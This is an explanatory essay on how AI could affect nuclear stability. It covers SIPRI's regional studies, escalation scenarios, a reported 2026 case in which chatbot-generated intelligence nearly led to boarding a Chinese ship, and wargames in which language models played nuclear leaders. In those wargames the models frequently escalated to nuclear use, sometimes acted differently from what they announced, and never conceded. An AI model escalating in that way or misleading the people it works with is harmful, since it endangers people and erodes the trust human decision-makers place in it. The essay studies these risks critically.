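Euro-Atlantic experts generally agreed that Western states would not put nuclear weapons on fully autonomous vehicles. The American B-21 bomber can in principle fly without a crew, but Verbruggen reports that France and the United States have said people will fly all nuclear missions for now. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist who wrote for the Euro-Atlantic volume, attributes Russia's greater interest in such vehicles to its relative insecurity. On this view, states that doubt their existing forces will accept more of the risk that autonomous vehicles bring.

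### Belief and the five reactions

In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues expected that turning the newest AI into such military capabilities would take many years, perhaps decades. But they thought that fear of a rival's software could cause trouble much sooner. Outsiders cannot inspect that software, and an autonomous drone may look identical to one under remote control.

Depending on its money, technology and politics, an insecure nuclear-armed state could do one or more of five things:

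1. Join a capability race on AI, perhaps fielding systems before they are safe.
2. Build or modernise nuclear weapons to offset a rival's lead.
3. Change its nuclear doctrine, for example by giving up a no-first-use policy.
4. Put its nuclear weapons on higher alert.
5. Automate its launch policy, as the Soviet Union did with Perimetr.

The 2020 report's best evidence for such a reaction concerns Russia. In 2014 the United States announced its Third Offset Strategy, which presented AI as a technology that would transform warfare. According to the analysts Vasily Kashin and Michael Raska, Russia meant to respond as the United States had in the 1950s, by relying on tactical nuclear weapons to make up for conventional weakness. Russia was reacting to a plan, years before most of the new weapons existed. But it had other reasons to invest in nuclear weapons, including its conventional weakness,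 so the example cannot isolate the effect of AI.

Participants at the East Asian and South Asian workshops worried about pressure on no-first-use policies. China and India have both pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, so their deterrents depend entirely on the weapons that would survive an attack. Several experts argued that the United States was pursuing "absolute security" through more accurate nuclear weapons and better missile defences. They feared that states with no-first-use policies might respond by adopting more offensive postures or even considering a first strike.

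One expert at the East Asian workshop thought that American advances had not yet had a major effect on China's policy, but saw a danger that a second strike might become a "third strike", a phrase Saalman also uses. An attacker might be able to hit the surviving weapons again before their owner could launch them, so retaliation would come too late to matter. The expert predicted that threatened states would have to respond and that alliances might turn into technological groupings.

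Only Russia and the United States had weapons ready to launch within minutes in 2020. China, India and Pakistan were reportedly moving away from storing warheads and delivery systems separately, particularly as they prepared to send nuclear weapons to sea. Some workshop participants doubted that AI would lead a state to raise its alert level unless relations were already deteriorating badly. In 2025, Su and colleagues still considered a shift to launch on warning possible. India's reported interest in long-range warning radars is consistent with such a shift, but nothing in the public record links it to a fear of AI.

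### Three regional perspectives

The three volumes emphasize different dangers. The Euro-Atlantic volume concentrates on brittle software and on governments that might adopt it too early. Participants in SIPRI's workshops generally agreed that nuclear-armed states should learn the technology's limits before adopting it. Western states can follow this advice more easily than most, because their forces are comparatively secure.

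In East Asia, experts paid more attention to imbalances of power. AI could help a weaker state there protect its forces or threaten a stronger opponent. The experts thought insecurity might lead some states to adopt unmanned delivery systems. Some also saw merit in machine judgement, and a government that expects machines to be more objective than people will presumably be less reluctant to rely on them.

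The project's South Asian contributors wrote about states that were still catching up in military AI. Topychkanov traces the region's concern to 1988, before either India or Pakistan was openly nuclear-armed, when an Indian minister, K. N. Singh, warned the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that advanced electronics might make nuclear command systems "increasingly automated". Three decades later, Topychkanov finds India's progress in military AI modest and Pakistan's harder to see, partly because defence research in both countries is underfunded and inefficient. His contributors did not expect AI to cause a nuclear war in the region in the foreseeable future, though most thought it could affect strategic stability.

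Kritika Roy, then at the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi, gives a practical reason for this restraint. India's defence procurement system is risk-averse and slow to adopt new technology, although the Ministry of Defence was advised in 2018 to make the country a significant power in military AI, including in the nuclear field. Roy also discusses the stability–instability paradox, in which nuclear weapons prevent all-out war but leave room for smaller conflicts. Better detection could help India and Pakistan monitor each other, or it could create a false impression of the other side's abilities and encourage a pre-emptive strike. She does not hold AI solely responsible for the region's instability.

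Saima Aman Sial, of the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, sees benefits for Pakistan in better early warning and situational awareness. But she worries about putting machine learning into nuclear systems, especially alongside pre-emptive doctrines.

The retired Indian rear admiral Sanatan Kulshrestha argues in the volume that swarms of small drones carrying nanoenergetic explosives, which react faster because their particles are so small, could do as much damage as a primitive atomic bomb without the radiation. An attacker could then devastate an enemy without breaking the taboo on nuclear first use. The forecasts he cites vary widely, from a doubling of existing weapons' power to the same power from as little as a hundredth of the mass. The Hiroshima bomb released energy equal to about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, so even at a hundredth of the mass, an equivalent swarm would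 have to carry 150 tonnes of explosive, or one kilogram on each of 150,000 drones. Small, accurate drones seem more dangerous as a way to disable launchers and radars than as a substitute for a nuclear weapon.

Of the two Sri Lankan contributors, Yanitra Kumaraguru calls for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, while Malinda Meegoda prefers practical steps to build confidence between the region's governments.

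Change in South Asia has sped up since 2020. Sahar Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, writes that AI does not yet run nuclear launch systems there but that India and Pakistan are rapidly integrating it into their conventional forces. She argues that this is already changing how a crisis could escalate, because it speeds up weapons, shortens decision time and affects each side's perception of who has the advantage. Her argument supports Verbruggen's view that AI's effects on strategic stability go far beyond nuclear weapons.

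### What the adoption tables rest on

Comparing regions requires some knowledge of what each state has. Boulanin and colleagues' tables for the eight states list, for each application, whether AI is in use, an example, its stage of development and what is known about it.

Even the American table contains a good deal of guesswork. For three hypersonic weapons, the researchers could write only that machine learning and autonomy "may" help with guidance, and they based one of these entries on photographs of a prototype under a bomber's wing. Most other entries are research projects. Several entries in Pakistan's table are cruise missiles that navigate by comparing the ground below with a stored map, a technique much older than the recent advances in machine learning that prompted SIPRI's project.

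North Korea's table has the weakest evidence behind it. The reconnaissance entry comes from a South Korean news site's account of university research on mobile robots, which the SIPRI team thought North Korea might one day apply to drones. The command and control entry refers to a unit of North Korea's intelligence service that a research institute in Seoul had described, with no details of any AI. The rows for delivery systems and missile defence are blank. Yet the table counts AI as "in use" for both reconnaissance and command and control, while listing the status of both as research and development. A reader who skimmed the table could easily conclude that North Korea had AI in its nuclear forces, but according to the accompanying text, nobody has shown that it does.

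There was better evidence of North Korea's civilian AI skills than of any military programme. From 1997 the Korea Computer Center developed a program for the board game go that won six international computer competitions. A 2016 article from Kim Il Sung University on speech recognition imitated foreign work. International sanctions and restricted internet access probably slowed further progress by limiting hardware and training data. This is weak evidence about military plans. Workshop participants often warned about North Korea, but they based their warnings more on its insecurity and political system than on any known programme.

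### When catching up is stabilising

SIPRI upheld its regional hypothesis only conditionally. It found that AI could destabilise a rivalry if it widened the gap between the two sides' nuclear forces, but might stabilise one if it narrowed the gap or if the rivals were already equals, because both sides would then accept that they were vulnerable.

Equal forces do not guarantee stability. Suppose states A and B each have 100 missiles, and both acquire sensors that allow them to destroy 98 of the other's in a surprise attack. Their forces are equal, but in a crisis each has a strong reason to fire first. If both had used AI to hide their missiles instead, they would still be equal but much safer. It is therefore more useful to ask whether AI does more to help a state find its rival's weapons or protect its own.

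South Asia presents a further problem for SIPRI's rule, which gives no single answer for India, Pakistan and China. If India invests more in AI to keep pace with China, it widens its lead over Pakistan. India was spending about $480 million a year on AI in 2018, while Pakistan's government spent about $3.3 million. Pakistan can respond by importing technology from China, which supplied 55 per cent of its arms imports between 2008 and 2018, but this would renew India's concern about the partnership between its two rivals.

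Haste can also cancel the benefit of catching up. A weaker state that quickly deploys autonomous launchers may convince its enemy that some would survive an attack, but it may also have skipped tests that would have revealed a fault. Experts at SIPRI's workshops thought that North Korean systems of this kind would not change deterrence relations but would be more vulnerable to malfunction, hacking and deception, any of which could lead to accidental nuclear use. Catching up is safest when a state uses AI for tasks such as maintaining or guarding missiles, which can help its weapons survive and where a failure would not launch anything.

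## How a crisis could escalate to nuclear use

Leaders who fear for their nuclear forces have a reason to fire early, but they are unlikely to do so outside a crisis. Experts at SIPRI's workshops discussed how AI might start such a crisis or make one worse. In most scenarios, a government misreads what it sees. In others, leaders decide that using a nuclear weapon is their best remaining option.

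### The Murmansk scenario

One participant devised a scenario set near Murmansk, a major Russian naval base, which Boulanin and colleagues describe as follows:

1. Underwater detection lines pick up an unknown object that could be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo.
2. Russia puts its naval and aviation forces on high alert.
3. American early-warning and surveillance systems detect the change, and the United States raises its own alert level.
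4. The object proves to be a surveillance drone from an American ally that has no nuclear weapons. The ally meant it to stay outside Russian waters, lost control of it and did not tell Washington.

AI matters mostly at the start of the escalation. A drone that steers itself can stray without its owner knowing where it is, and Russian officers have to consider an autonomous torpedo only because such weapons are now possible. The two alerts don't require AI, since Cold War sensors and commanders could have produced them.

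Failed communication then escalated the crisis. The ally did not warn Washington, so Washington could not warn Moscow, and neither nuclear power asked the other what was happening. A message at any of these points could have stopped the escalation. More reliable drone software would make the original accident rarer, but it would not fix these failures of communication.

Workshop participants thought underwater vehicles were more likely than aircraft to cause escalation, because navies struggle to identify objects or signal their intentions under water. Boulanin and colleagues call the Murmansk scenario a remote possibility. It ends with two forces on alert, and something else would have to go wrong before nuclear use, such as a false alarm or a collision at sea.

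The scenario is most useful for showing that a state without nuclear weapons could set two nuclear powers against each other. SIPRI saw a similar danger in East Asia. At a 2015 dialogue between Chinese and American experts, a Chinese military expert said that China would consider it an act of war if Japan intercepted a Chinese ballistic missile on behalf of the United States.

### The drone that China returned

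In December 2016 China seized an American underwater drone and returned it within a week, and relations between the two countries did not suffer much. Boulanin and colleagues are certain that seizing a crewed submarine would have ended differently.

An American participant used the case to argue that unmanned systems do not make escalation more likely. The participant thought they make "grey zone" conflict, meaning military operations without a declared war, more likely, because losing a machine does a government little political harm. The argument is persuasive for peacetime, but less so for the Murmansk scenario, where the officers have only a sonar contact, whereas China had the drone and could see what it was. States may also send more drones into sensitive waters if losing them does little political harm, which would create more chances for a mistake.

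Participants considered whether an adversary might mistake a surveillance drone for an armed one, or suspect that a conventionally armed drone carried a nuclear weapon. They did not think either mistake would be enough to cause nuclear escalation in the near term. They found both scenarios especially implausible between China and India or China and the United States, partly because of the Chinese and Indian no-first-use policies. A Chinese expert was more worried about cyberattacks, which either side could use to weaken the other without firing a weapon.

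### South Asia and the fighting of May 2025

Participants in SIPRI's project thought misread drones were unlikely to trigger escalation between India and Pakistan, because both countries were only beginning to adopt armed drones and both had recently shown restraint. In February 2019, after a suicide bomber killed 40 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, the two countries' air forces struck each other's territory, but nuclear alert levels reportedly did not change. Participants thought the scenario would become a serious problem if both countries had armed drones and a confrontation had already brought them close to a nuclear alert. A Pakistani participant expected Pakistan to escalate in that situation, because its conventional forces are weaker and it has not ruled out using nuclear weapons first.

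The fighting of May 2025 came closer to those conditions. After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India struck Pakistani territory on 7 May. Both sides then used drones on a large scale. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 of them in a single night, and Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Israeli-made drones launched by India.

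The clearest nuclear signal came on 10 May, after Indian missiles hit Pakistani air bases. One of the bases, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said that no meeting had taken place and none was planned. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

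SIPRI's participants were therefore right about the outcome, but one of their reasons no longer holds, because India and Pakistan now have many drones and use them against each other. They still stopped after four days, and no public evidence suggests that either side mistook a drone for a nuclear weapon. The strike on Nur Khan looks more dangerous than any drone, because Pakistan could have read it as an attack on its nuclear command. Pakistan made the nuclear signal, as the Pakistani participant had expected. But four days is a short test, and a longer war would give both sides many more chances to misread each other.

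### Deepfakes and third parties

A third party could also deliberately mislead a nuclear-armed state by feeding false signals to its sensors or false images to its public and leaders. In 2020, the leading method for making deepfakes had one program produce forgeries and another try to detect them, until the forgeries were good enough to pass.

SIPRI took its main example from the security analyst Mark Fitzpatrick. In his scenario, a hostile group releases fake evidence that chemical or biological weapons have killed American soldiers in Syria. American doctrine might permit a nuclear response to such an attack, and people begin to ask online whether the United States will launch one. More fake evidence then suggests that American nuclear forces are going on high alert, which gives other nuclear-armed states a reason to raise their own alert levels.

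Workshop participants thought this technically possible but difficult. The group would need expertise, data, a campaign to spread the material to the right people, and a motive. Some participants suggested Jaish-e-Mohammed, an armed group that reportedly benefits from tension between India and Pakistan, but such groups have simpler ways to cause a crisis. Fitzpatrick thought that intelligence services would eventually expose the fakes, so nuclear use was unlikely. Indian and Pakistani participants were less reassured, pointing out that a crisis requires only one state to believe the disinformation.

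Doubts about the cost of synthetic media are now out of date. According to GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts*, widely available tools have made synthetic media faster to produce than ever, and Iran has used them to spread false narratives with Russian and Chinese help. Doubts about its effect are stronger, since a government would still check a video against its own intelligence before acting on it. But checking takes time, and cheap forgeries can make people distrust genuine material. In a crisis, leaders might dismiss a real recording of their adversary ordering forces to stand down.

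### Bad advice from a trusted system

A government's own AI systems can also mislead it. In a June 2025 SIPRI paper on how AI outside nuclear systems could contribute to nuclear escalation, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer warn that even a decision-support system that only describes a situation, without recommending a response, may push a commander towards escalation through its choice of words or the format of its output. They think AI is good at puzzles, such as calculating where a missile will land, but much worse at mysteries, such as what an adversary intends.

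Mistakes of this kind can escalate to the nuclear level because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either type of warhead. A state might use AI to plan a cyberattack on a satellite for a conventional military purpose, and its adversary might conclude that the attack was meant to disable its nuclear deterrent.

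Chernavskikh and Palayer note that the danger also depends on who can order a launch. In France, Russia and the United States the leader decides alone, while China may require a collective decision. They recommend several layers of human authorisation, which would reduce the chance that one misleading briefing leads to a strike.

A case from 2026 closely matches their warning. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed that an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East had circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. It said the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to their sources, as summarised by Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot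 about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the claim look reliable.

Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) goes further and treats it as an event that could have led to human extinction. That would have taken many more steps, including China responding to the boarding with force and both governments then escalating to nuclear use. The account rests on anonymous sources.

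Even so, this incident is better evidence than any of SIPRI's scenarios because it happened. It involved two nuclear-armed states, and a human was formally in charge throughout. Officials caught the mistake because they had time to look at the evidence behind the report. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) fear that leaders will have less time to do this in future, because AI can speed up escalation and overwhelm them with information.

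### Striking first on a prediction

The scenarios so far depend on misunderstanding. Boulanin and colleagues also describe two ways in which a state might knowingly start a nuclear war. In one, software searches intercepted messages, satellite images and other intelligence for patterns and predicts that an enemy is preparing an attack. The government then launches a preventive strike.

A Russian expert doubted that anyone could build such a system. There has been no nuclear attack since 1945, so engineers would have to train it on wargames, which have the same weakness as simulated attacks in early warning. Other participants doubted that leaders would act on the prediction without human intelligence or tangible evidence, such as the detection of a missile launch.

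Another problem is that real preparations for a nuclear attack are rare, so even a very accurate system can give far more false alarms than true ones. In an invented example, a system reviews the intelligence every week, detects 99 per cent of real preparations and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of other weeks. If the enemy prepares an attack in one week out of 10,000, or about once in 190 years, the system will give roughly 100 false alarms for every true one. A leader who struck first on such a warning would almost certainly be attacking an enemy that was not preparing to attack.

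General-purpose language models partly weaken the Russian expert's objection because they have learned from a vast range of text, including histories of past crises, and can offer a prediction without specialized training data. But nobody can check their accuracy against real nuclear attacks either, and a fluent explanation may make an untested prediction more convincing.

### Nuclear weapons as an offset

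Workshop participants found it more credible that a state might use nuclear weapons to make up for conventional weakness, and North Korea was the usual example. Boulanin and colleagues give AI a secondary role, as one of several causes of the conventional imbalance, and assume that the two states are already at war or in a deep crisis.

The war in Ukraine offers a partial test. Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in 2024 to put more emphasis on attacks from the air and explicitly include drones among the threats that could justify nuclear use. Chernavskikh and Palayer link this change to Russia's concern about drone incursions, and report that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, even though the targets were part of its nuclear forces. Its threshold for nuclear use therefore seems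 higher than a literal reading of the doctrine suggests, although an attacker cannot know how much higher.

### Language models in simulated crises

SIPRI's experts had to guess how AI would behave in a nuclear crisis, but researchers can now put language models into simulated ones. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself.

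On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also added random accidents that replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the player whose action was replaced was told that it was an accident.

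The table gives the share of games in which each model reached three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Of the all-out wars in the last column, Gemini chose one deliberately, while GPT-5.2 reached two only because accidents escalated its choices. One of those choices was a campaign of nuclear strikes that it had described as "strictly limited". No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

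GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A government that tested it only without deadlines would have considered it cautious. The models' predictions were also unreliable at the most dangerous moments, which matters for decisions about preventive strikes. In two games, Gemini expected restraint from GPT-5.2 on the turn that ended in all-out nuclear war.

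These figures do not show how often a real government advised by AI would use nuclear weapons. Each model made only 14 appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself, so one appearance changes its percentage by about seven points. Payne assigned the leaders personalities, including a tolerance for risk, and every game produced a winner, which may have encouraged aggression. He built the deadlines into particular scenarios and acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. Accidents in the games could only worsen the crisis. Because models played both sides, the games do not show whether a human leader would have taken a model's advice.

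Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all of Payne's games were in English and asks whether the cultural associations of other languages could strengthen restraint. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame, in which two nuclear-armed AI players had a border dispute, and argued in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows what causes models to escalate. Until researchers find out, a developer who makes a model behave calmly in one simulation cannot be confident that it will do so in another.

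### SIPRI's recommendations

Boulanin and colleagues made four recommendations to governments and experts:

1. Raise awareness of the risks, so that all sides share a vocabulary and a realistic sense of the danger.
2. Increase transparency about military AI and its place in nuclear forces.
3. Work together on shared problems, such as how to test whether an AI system is safe.
4. Discuss, and if possible agree on, concrete limits to AI in the nuclear field.

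Some of the proposed measures would help in the Murmansk scenario. Each state could name a point of contact for military AI, since responsibility is usually spread across several ministries and foreign officials do not know whom to call. States could announce exercises, tests and seabed exploration that others might mistake for a threat. They could also agree to keep autonomous surveillance vehicles out of certain areas. This would be easier to check than a limit on software, because a state could identify a violation by finding a drone in a forbidden area, without reading its code. To address the failure in this scenario, though, the measures would have to cover allies without nuclear weapons and require states to report a lost drone quickly.

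The most disputed proposal was that all nuclear-armed states should adopt a no-first-use policy. Boulanin and colleagues considered this one of the most effective ways to prevent the escalation they describe, but some participants, notably from Russia and the United States, disagreed. American allies in Europe and East Asia are also an obstacle, because they rely on the possibility of an American nuclear response to a conventional attack. Boulanin and colleagues therefore thought universal adoption highly unlikely.

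A pledge would also help only as far as other states believed it. In a crisis, Russian officers who thought they had detected an American torpedo would have little reason to trust a promise that Washington could break without warning. But participants relied on the Chinese and Indian pledges when they judged escalation in Asia unlikely, so that judgment would be weaker if either country gave up its policy.

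Arms control has weakened since SIPRI made its proposals. New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, three years after Russia suspended its participation. Limits on AI are harder to agree on without an existing framework for negotiations. In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues thought the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee was the only suitable UN forum, but none of the nuclear-weapon states supported the Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command.

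Transparency is now more necessary because, without the treaty's inspections and data exchanges, each side depends more on its own sensors and on guesses about the other's plans. It is also more realistic than a new treaty, because a government can publish its policy or name a contact without waiting for its rivals. There has been some progress of this kind on human control. By SIPRI's count in June 2025, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) puts the number at seven, though it includes statements made "in some form". These promises would not have stopped the operation against the Chinese ship, because humans made every decision in it.
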